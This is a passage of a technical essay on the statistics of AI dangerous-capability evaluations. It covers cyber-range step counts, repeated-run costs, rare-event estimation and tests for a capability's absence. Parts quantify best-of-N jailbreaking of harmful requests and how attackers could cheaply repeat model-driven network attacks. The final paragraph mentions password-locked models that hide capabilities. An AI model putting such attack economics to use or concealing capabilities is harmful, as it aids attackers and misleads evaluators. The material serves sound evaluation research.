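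Steps aren't equal units either, because the designers of the range decided where one step ends and the next begins, and one hard step may take more skill than ten easy ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a stall could mean the model lacks the skill for that particular step or can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker, because a model that lacks one skill may need human help only once.

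A model also can't attempt a later step until it has got past the earlier ones, so ten runs of 32 steps amount to far fewer than 320 independent tests. If the same obstacle stops every run, we have ten failures at that obstacle and no evidence about whether the model could complete the steps after it.

AISI's graphs of average steps include several models with 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Part of any change in those models' curves beyond 10 million tokens may therefore come from averaging over fewer runs. The shaded bands show the lowest and highest run, and are not confidence intervals. A band tends to widen as evaluators add runs, because each new run may set a new extreme, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. For roughly bell-shaped results, ten runs give a band about a third wider than five runs do.

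Publishing the last step reached in each run would avoid most of these problems. For Mythos Preview, that would be ten numbers, from which readers could work out the average, the completion rate and any step where several runs stopped.

### Many runs of one task, or a few runs of many

All the intervals so far concern the success rate on one particular task. An evaluator who wants to know how a model does on a whole class of tasks has a second source of uncertainty, because the tasks differ and the test includes only some of them. If a test has T tasks with n runs of each, the standard error of the average score (its typical distance from the true average for the class) is

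SE = √(B/T + W/(T·n)),

where B measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a class of tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true average is 50%. The variance between tasks, B, is then 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance within a task, W, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The evaluator can do at most 100 runs.

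| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 100 runs | 40 percentage points |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs of each | 9 percentage points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run of each | 5 percentage points |

With a single task, the evaluator will report a rate near 90% or 10%, about 40 points from the true average. Treating the 100 runs as independent tests of the whole class would give a standard error of about 3 points for the single task and about 5 points for each of the other designs. Only the figure for the design with 100 tasks would be right.

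AISI's suite of short cyber exercises is close to the middle design. AISI makes five attempts at each task in the 70-task version it uses for comparisons over time. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level. If a model solves six of those eight every time and never solves the other two, it succeeds in 30 of 40 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval from 59% to 87%. But the repeated runs add no information, because each task always gives the same result. Counting each task once, with six successes out of eight, gives an interval from 35% to 97%.

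On AISI's short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the range "The Last Ones", it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than exercises.

A quirk in a task also affects every run of it. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. All 23 successful runs had this advantage. The high success rates are precise estimates for the range as AISI built it, but a hundred more runs on it wouldn't show how the models would do with the router configured correctly.

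Evaluators can account for both sources of uncertainty with hierarchical resampling. They draw a new list of tasks at random from the original list, putting each task back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, they resample its runs in the same way. They recalculate the score from the resampled data and repeat the procedure many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. AISI uses 1,000 resamples for its time horizons.

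If a score depends heavily on one task, it will vary widely as that task drops in and out of the resamples, and the interval will be wide. But resampling can't add tasks that the evaluators never wrote. If there is only one range, every resample contains it, and the interval reflects only the variation between runs.

Having many tasks also lets evaluators measure how many tasks a model can do separately from how reliably it does them. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. They define reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. On AISI's short exercises, newer models could do more tasks and did them more reliably, with most of the improvement on the harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues left "The Last Ones" out of this analysis because it is only one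 task.

The two measures partly overlap. A model with a true success rate of 30% on a task meets the two-in-five rule only 47% of the time, while one with a rate of 60% meets it 91% of the time. The older model may therefore have already been able to do some tasks that appear newly within reach, only less reliably. The rule is also too strict for establishing a dangerous capability, because it discards a single success even if the logs show that it was genuine.

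### Time horizons and their ceiling

Time horizons also combine results from many tasks. Evaluators commonly estimate them by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula earlier, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

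The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, h. It equals h / 4^(1/β), so with β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. On the same curve, the model would still complete a 36-hour task in one of ten attempts on average, so neither horizon is a limit on what it can do.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in its suite. Some tasks that people do quickly are also hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy for them, so two tasks that take an expert equally long may have very different success rates.

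The estimate depends on the model's success rate dropping on some tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest exercises, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Because the curve has no drop to fit, these results set no meaningful upper bound on the horizon. For example, with β = 1, raising the 50% horizon from 2,000 hours to 20,000 changes the predicted success rate on a 12-hour task only from 99.4% to 99.9%, and no realistic number of runs could distinguish the two.

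Even with a perfect score, the lower bound is uncertain, because a model that can solve only 54% of all tasks of that kind could still succeed on six out of six. The fitted curve gives a firmer lower bound because it also uses the shorter tasks, but this assumes that success falls smoothly with task length. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to determine how sharply reliability would drop on longer ones.

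METR's software suite has a similar ceiling. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 270 hours, was far outside the range the suite can measure reliably. An estimate that high shows that the tasks are too easy to find the model's limit, so it is no reason to expect the model to finish a 270-hour project. The remedy is longer and harder tasks, which AISI is developing.

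Evaluators also use horizons to measure the pace of progress. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how long they take to double. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. To check whether the later estimate depended on any one model, AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, horizons would grow 7.6-fold with a doubling time of 4.1 months, 5.3-fold with 5.0 months, and 2.8-fold with 8 months.

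This check suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval. Every model took the same tests, so the range doesn't account for errors in the tasks. If AISI had overestimated every task's length by half, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be the same. But if it had overestimated only the long tasks, for which it has the fewest timings of human experts, the newest models would seem to have improved faster than they did. METR's results for software tasks provide a more independent check. From them, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

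AISI's estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months cover only the period before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Both models are close to the suite's ceiling, so it can show that they are above the old trend line but not how far above.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs evaluators need depends on the claim they want to support and on the true success rate, which they don't know beforehand. They can plan by calculating how many runs would give them a good chance, say 80%, of getting enough evidence to support the claim if it is true. The table shows these numbers for three common claims about one task.

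| Claim | Evidence required | If the true rate is | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task at least sometimes | One verified success | 30% | 5 |
| | | 10% | 16 |
| The model usually succeeds | A 95% interval entirely above 50% | 80% | 20 |
| | | 60% | About 200 |
| The new version succeeds more often than the old one | Fisher's test with p below 0.05 | 60%, up from 30% | About 50 of each |
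| | | 40%, up from 30% | About 375 of each |

AISI's ten runs in April were enough to support the first claim. They could have supported the second only if the model had succeeded at least nine times, because eight successes in ten give an interval that starts at 44%. Ten runs of each checkpoint were far too few to support the third claim unless the improvement was very large.

More runs may be affordable even for long attacks. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, 50 runs of each of two model versions would cost about $8,500, and 375 runs of each would cost about $64,000. Spending $8,500 to check a reported doubling in a model's ability to attack networks is small next to what a government might spend responding to it. Spending $64,000 is harder to justify to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which would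 seldom change what defenders should do.

All these numbers apply to one network. Extending any of the three claims to small company networks in general requires testing on more ranges, and experts have to build each one.

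## When success is rare: repeated attempts, cost and forecasts

A success rate of 1% sounds like inability, and in a person it usually is. An attacker with a language model is in a different position, because another attempt may cost only a few dollars and one success may be enough. If each run succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs, the chance that all N runs fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so

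P(at least one success in N runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each run has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 runs and a 95% chance after 299. Whether that amounts to a working capability depends mostly on what the runs cost and what happens when one fails.

### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. Since it takes 1/p runs on average to get one success,

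expected cost per success = c/p,

where c is the average cost of a run. The table gives Irregular's results for an unnamed leading model on two challenges. In the encryption challenge, the model has to exploit a program that uses encryption incorrectly. In the network challenge, it has to move from machine to machine and exploit a publicly known flaw. The last two rows come from the first formula and assume independent runs.

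| | Encryption challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Runs for an even chance | 41 | 17 |
| Runs for a 95% chance | 175 | 71 |

An attacker would need to spend about $670 for a 95% chance of solving the encryption challenge and about $2,850 for the same chance at the network challenge. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks a capability if it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time, so they would have to conclude that this model can't do the encryption challenge. Their bound suits researchers who want to know what training has added to a model, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a criminal who can spend $700 on repeated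 attempts.

Estimating cost also helps with UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks every token at random. If each try cost a thousandth of a cent, getting one particular 20-token command from it would cost about $10⁹⁵. An evaluator who states the cost doesn't have to decide how reliable a model must be before it "can" do something.

Irregular has a commercial interest in this argument. It tests models for developers, including OpenAI, whose report on GPT-5.2-Codex has a section on Irregular's evaluations, and a measure that makes low success rates look serious makes such testing look more valuable. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but Irregular doesn't say how many runs the percentages are based on. If there were one success in 24 runs, the rate would be about 4.16%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per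 success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

Low success rates are also sensitive to false successes. If a leaked answer or a scoring fault produced a pass in 1% of runs, those false passes would make up more than half of a 1.7% success rate, and a real success would cost about $540 instead of $224. When there are only a few successes, evaluators can read the log of every one.

The published costs could also be too high. Successful runs at the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, far less than the average run, because failed runs continued until they reached a limit of 1,000 iterations. An attacker could give up sooner. If every success came within the first $10, stopping all runs at $10 would cut the expected cost from $965 to about $240, though some successes may have cost more. Irregular argues that evaluators should base cutoffs on what attackers can afford, because a fixed number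 of iterations is arbitrary. However, it still used a fixed limit of 1,000 tool calls per run when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *Model Evaluation*.

Comparing costs can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a large model succeeds in 10% of runs, which cost $50 each, and a small one succeeds in 2% of runs, which cost $2 each. The large model costs $500 per success and the small one $100, so an attacker would choose the small model despite its lower success rate. Costs also go out of date quickly. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 now but might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars.

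### When failures have consequences

Evaluators normally give the model a fresh copy of the target for each run, but a real network doesn't reset itself. A failed attack may alert the defender, who can then block the attacker or repair the weakness. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of ending the attacker's campaign in this way. An attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and end the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before the campaign ends is therefore

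P(success) = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, and the defender catches one failure in a hundred and then stops the campaign, the attacker eventually gets in 63% of the time. This falls to 15% if the defender catches one failure in ten, and to 1.7% if the first failure always ends the campaign. To have an even chance against a defender who catches one failure in ten, the attacker would need a model with a success rate of about 9%. More money doesn't help, because the defender stops the campaign before the attacker's money runs out.

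Irregular acknowledges that its argument applies mainly to attackers with modest resources who try many systems and don't mind failing at most of them. A state-backed group that wants to get into one sensitive system may face legal or political consequences if the defender detects it, so a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more to the group than cost.

But detection may protect only the defender who notices the attack. If the attacker can move on to a similar target after each failure, every attempt still has the same chance of success, and a success costs c/p on average. Defenders can raise this cost by sharing what they learn about an attack so that other companies can block it.

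Some attackers can also practise where nobody is watching. Someone looking for weaknesses in an open-source program can download it, run the model against the copy hundreds of times and use only the exploit that worked. The defender then sees one attempt with a high chance of success, even though the model failed in nearly every run.

In biology, a failure may alert nobody but still be expensive to identify. If checking one answer costs v, the expected cost per success becomes

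(c + v)/p.

For a network attack, v is often close to zero. Suppose instead that a novice had to spend $1,000 in a laboratory to check each set of instructions. With Irregular's figures of 1.7% and $3.81, a success would cost about $59,000, nearly all of it for laboratory work. Doubling the model's success rate would halve this cost, but cheaper tokens would hardly reduce it.

### When attempts are not independent

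The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. This assumption can be badly wrong, as two invented models show. Model E has a 2% chance of success in every attempt on every target. Model F always succeeds on 2% of targets and never on the others. The table assumes that the attacker picks targets at random from a very large pool.

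| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into one target in 100 attempts | 87% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one success with a single attempt on each of 100 targets | 87% | 87% |
| Expected number of targets entered with 100 attempts on each of 100 targets | 87 | 2 |

An attacker who wants to get into one particular company should prefer Model E. The two models are equally good for an attacker who will settle for any company and has only one attempt at each. Defenders may be able to stop Model F completely if they can work out what the vulnerable 2% of systems have in common and repair them, but against Model E they must protect every target.

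For a fixed number of runs, running each of many tasks once gives the most precise average, but only repeated runs on the same tasks can distinguish these models. In ten runs on each of 100 tasks, each model would succeed about 20 times on average. Model E's successes would be spread across about 18 tasks, while Model F's would all fall on about two.

Real models are likely to be somewhere in between, with different success rates on different tasks. Anyone who puts the average rate into the formula is treating the model as Model E and will overestimate what repeated attempts achieve. Using each task's observed rate instead tends to underestimate it, because a task with no successes in 100 runs is then assigned a zero chance of success, however many times the attacker tries.

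Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to avoid both errors. They studied repeated attempts to make a model comply with 159 harmful requests. They assume that each request has its own success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have never succeeded then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

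share left after N attempts ≈ share left after n attempts × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts that the evaluators made and α is a number that they estimate from the results. Suppose that 30% of requests remain after 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, about 12% should remain. If every request had the same success rate, only 0.0006% would, and if the remaining requests were impossible, as for Model F, it would still be 30%.

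Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models, with two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Predictions based on each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points. In one case the true share was 92.6%. Their method predicted 89.4%, and the observed rates gave 77.2%.

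The best method of attack also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in the request was less successful on the first attempt than using text from a model trained to write attacks, but more successful by the fifteenth. An evaluator who tried each method only once would have misjudged which works better for a persistent attacker.

However, the "true" shares depend on the judges, and over 1,000 attempts a judge has many chances to count a refusal as a success. For the random changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. A second limitation is that Feng and colleagues studied willingness to comply rather than skill at hacking. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail at some tasks however often it tries, and a Beta curve fitted to its successes on other tasks could wrongly predict that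 it would eventually succeed.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who gives the model the log of its last failure may improve its chances in the next run, and then the formula for independent attempts underestimates the overall chance of success.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

The lowest success rate that evaluators need to measure depends on the attacker's budget. At AISI's figure of $85 for a long run on "The Last Ones", an attacker with $10,000 can afford 117 runs. A model that succeeds once in a thousand runs would give that attacker only an 11% chance of taking over the network. With $1 million, an attacker could make more than 11,000 runs and would have a 69% chance even with a model that succeeds once in 10,000. Evaluators would need thousands of runs to see one success at that rate.

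Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two indirect methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into stages that the model has to complete in a fixed order. Evaluators measure the success rate at each stage, starting the model from a point where the earlier stages are already complete, and multiply the results:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

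where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second stage once the first is complete.

Suppose a task has two stages and the model completes each one time in 20. Its overall success rate is 1 in 400, so 100 full runs would probably produce no successes, and about 95 of them would end before the second stage. If each stage takes half a run, the same money pays for 100 separate attempts at each stage. The evaluators can then expect about five successes per stage. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of the overall rate, with a variance nearly ten times smaller than that of the estimate from full runs.

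Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure the success rate directly. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a full run as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the measured rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a right final answer as a success, the method usually underestimated the success rate, and the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. The milestones covered only some of the routes to a right answer.

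An attacker doesn't have to follow the route the designers intended. In AISI's range Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let models bypass the outer machines. If the first milestone had been to break into those machines, and the models had failed at it, the method would have estimated a success rate of zero, even though the models completed the range in all 23 uninterrupted runs.

The milestone method may also give too high an estimate. If evaluators start a later stage from a human-written solution, the model may begin in a better position than it would have reached by itself. Højmark and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from the models' own successful attempts at the earlier stages.

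Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the model gets stuck even with milestones. At each step, the evaluators sample N possible actions from the model and rank them by the probability that the model gave them. An expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress, and the model continues from there. If the chosen action is in position i, the evaluators multiply their estimate by

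1/(i(i + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. In a three-step task where the expert chooses positions 1, 1 and 3, the estimated success rate is 1/48, or about 2%.

This factor is too low for easy steps. It should be close to 1 when almost any action would work, but it can never exceed 1/2. A model that could complete ten easy steps every time would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the measured rates. Evaluators can still use the method to find out where a model needs help, as long as they don't report the result as a probability.

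These tests used models that are now far behind the best, on tasks much simpler than a cyber range. The flaw in expert best-of-N is arithmetic, so it would remain with any model. The milestone method may do worse today, because complex tasks offer more routes that the designers didn't foresee and stronger models are more likely to find them. Højmark and colleagues recommended using the methods that physicists and engineers use to estimate the probability of rare events.

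### Forecasts and rare-event sampling since 2024

Much of the later work on low probabilities is about products with many users rather than attackers who make many attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour that developers never see in testing is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, something that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

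Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such behaviour from a small test. They measure the probability that each query, meaning each prompt in the test, produces the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest one tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

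−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

In an invented example, the best of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million tries, and the best of 1,000 once in 10,000. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third, the best of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. This kind of forecast suits the study of misuse, because an attacker needs only the best of many prompts.

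Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

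If a forecast puts the cost of a success at $224 but is off by a factor of ten, the true cost could be $22 or $2,240. A forecast this imprecise may be good enough to warn a developer about a problem, but not to determine whether a particular attacker could afford a success. The forecasts also assume that queries in actual use resemble those in the test, but a determined attacker would adapt the prompts to the model's replies.

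Applying the method to hacking would also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any text. A network attack can take thousands of possible routes, so evaluators would have to estimate each prompt's success rate from repeated runs. In a similar but smaller-scale test, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best query would work more than half the time.

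Other researchers have followed the advice to borrow from rare-event sampling. One approach, importance sampling, takes samples from a model altered to show the behaviour more often, then weights them to correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the altered model seldom produces some of the ways the behaviour can occur. Expert best-of-N has a related weakness because it changes which actions the model takes without applying the right weights to correct for this.

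Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, as the milestone method does. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the traditional version is limited mainly by the need for experts to design the steps. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) let software choose the steps while it runs. They used this method to estimate how often very small models produce a particular token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

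Parulekar and Liu's method usually did better than the strongest competing method if overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. If underestimates counted much more heavily, the competing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. They therefore recommend choosing a method according to how harmful each kind of error would be. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, this favours the method that tends to overestimate, even though it produces more false alarms.

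Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues had suggested, avoids the milestone method's assumption of a fixed route. The software starts many outputs at once, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies outputs in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose two of 100 equally weighted outputs seem more likely than the rest to end in the event. Their combined weight is 2%, so if the software turns them into 50 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.04%. If five copies end in the event and no other output does, the estimated probability is 0.2%.

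Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the software groups the outputs. But the grouping affects how much the estimate varies, and the gains in precision so far are modest. They tested the method on a small model that wrote a toxic continuation of a particular story about once in 80,000 attempts. With the best grouping, the method was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many outputs. With two other groupings, it was less precise than ordinary sampling with the same number of outputs.

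Liu and colleagues tested the method only on written answers. To use it on a network attack, evaluators would have to copy the whole simulated network each time they copied a half-finished run, and they would need a way to tell which runs looked promising. For a short exercise, making more runs may be easier. At $3.81 each, a thousand runs would cost about $3,800, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed in about ten of them.

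## What can be concluded when the model never succeeds

A thousand runs may be affordable on a short exercise, but on a long attack evaluators often have only ten, and the model may fail all of them. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

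After ten failures, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 26%. This bound is one-sided because an evaluator who has seen no successes only needs to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 31%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983 for medical studies with no adverse events. Their rule of three puts the upper bound after n failures at about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is accurate unless n is very small. The costs in the table assume $85 per run, AISI's figure for a long run on "The Last Ones".

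| Failures, with no successes | Upper bound | Rule of three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | $425 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | $850 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | $8,500 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | About $25,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | $85,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. By the same equation, an attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. So however many times a model has failed, the results are still compatible with a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes as many runs as the evaluators did. This is the worst case, and someone who considered every success rate equally likely before testing would, after ten failures, give an attacker with ten runs a 48% chance.

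To bring the worst case down to 10%, evaluators need about 28 failures for every run that the attacker can afford. An attacker with $10,000 can make 117 long runs, so the evaluators would need about 3,300 failures, which would cost roughly $280,000.

### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treat absence as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀ and starts by assuming that the true success rate is at least that high. They may conclude that the capability is absent only if the result would be improbable under this assumption:

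P(k or fewer successes in n runs, if the rate is p₀) ≤ 0.05.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent. "Absent" means rarer than p₀, since no number of failures can show that a rate is exactly zero. If p₀ is 1%, the evaluator needs 299 runs to support the claim if none succeed, or 473 if one does. A single success therefore refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, but it doesn't necessarily refute the claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

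Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims. An underpowered evaluation has little chance of establishing that a capability is absent, even when it is. With p₀ at 1%, an evaluation of 100 runs has no chance, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 100 runs 37% of the time. The published conclusions may still be true, even though these evaluations didn't establish them.

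They also describe a sequential version, which lets the evaluator stop early. Stopping whenever the results look good would bias the test, but here the evaluator fixes the stopping rule beforehand. The method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, for which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula. The evaluator picks a second, lower rate p₁ that would be acceptable and keeps a running total:

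each failure adds ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], and each success adds ln(p₁/p₀), which is negative.

If p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 1%, each failure adds 0.041 to the total and each success subtracts 1.61. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the evaluator concludes that the capability is absent if the total reaches 2.94 and present if it reaches −2.94. It takes 72 runs without a success to conclude that the capability is absent, while two successes in the first eight runs are enough to conclude that it is present. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 181 runs. The sequential test needs roughly 110 on average if the true rate is 1%, which is consistent with the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for a capability that is truly absent.

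An evaluator would need only 59 runs if it rejected any model that succeeded even once. But that test would reject a model with an acceptable 1% success rate about 45% of the time, so a developer would have good reason to object.

Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model of at least one. If a model had ten capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, ten separate tests would make this error about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tests and p₀ at 1%, each test needs 528 failures instead of 299. A developer who claims only that the model lacks all ten capabilities doesn't need the correction, because there is still at most a 5% chance that a capability the model has will be missed by its own test.

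### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how far to change their mind. Kaur approaches this through the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a given testing budget. For a test of n prompts that produces no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ,

where p_u is the harm rate of an unsafe model and p_s that of an acceptable one. A value of 1 means that the clean result is no evidence, and values closer to 0 are stronger evidence of safety. If exactly one of the n prompts produces harm, the ratio is

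Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) · [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Kaur usually sets p_s to half of p_u. The table converts the results for 520 prompts, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench, into the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds.

| Unsafe rate p_u | No harmful output | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safe | 1.8 towards safe |
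| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safe | 1.9 towards unsafe |

When harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than one that shows harm. This reverses when the rate of harm falls below about 0.13%, and for very rare harms a clean result provides almost no evidence. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a larger benchmark makes clean results informative about rarer harms.

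The first half of this finding is less surprising than it sounds, because it compares two results that are both evidence of safety. An unsafe model with a 1% rate of harmful outputs should produce about five in 520 prompts, and an acceptable model between two and three, so a single harmful output favours the acceptable model, as zero does. A single harmful output points towards danger only if the unsafe model's rate is below about 0.27%.

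One harmful output can also at most double the odds that the model is unsafe, because the unsafe rate is only twice the acceptable one. That limit suits a question about rates, but if the question is whether the model can do something at all, one reproduced success is much stronger evidence. Kaur gives its likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive, while a result with no successes has a ratio close to 1 if successes are rare enough. Kaur warns against comparing these ratios with those in the table, since they apply to different questions.

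How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then approve the model only if Λ₀ is 0.01 or less. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

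A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with a testing procedure's chances of success against an unsafe model (q₁) and against an acceptable one (q₀). A failed red-team campaign, in which experts try to make the model cause harm, then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If q₀ were 85% instead, even five failed campaigns together would shift the odds less than ninefold. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to estimate.

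To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. If their procedure often fails to reveal the capability in that model, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built could serve as positive controls. Kaur complains that developers often have such models but almost never report how the procedure performs on them.

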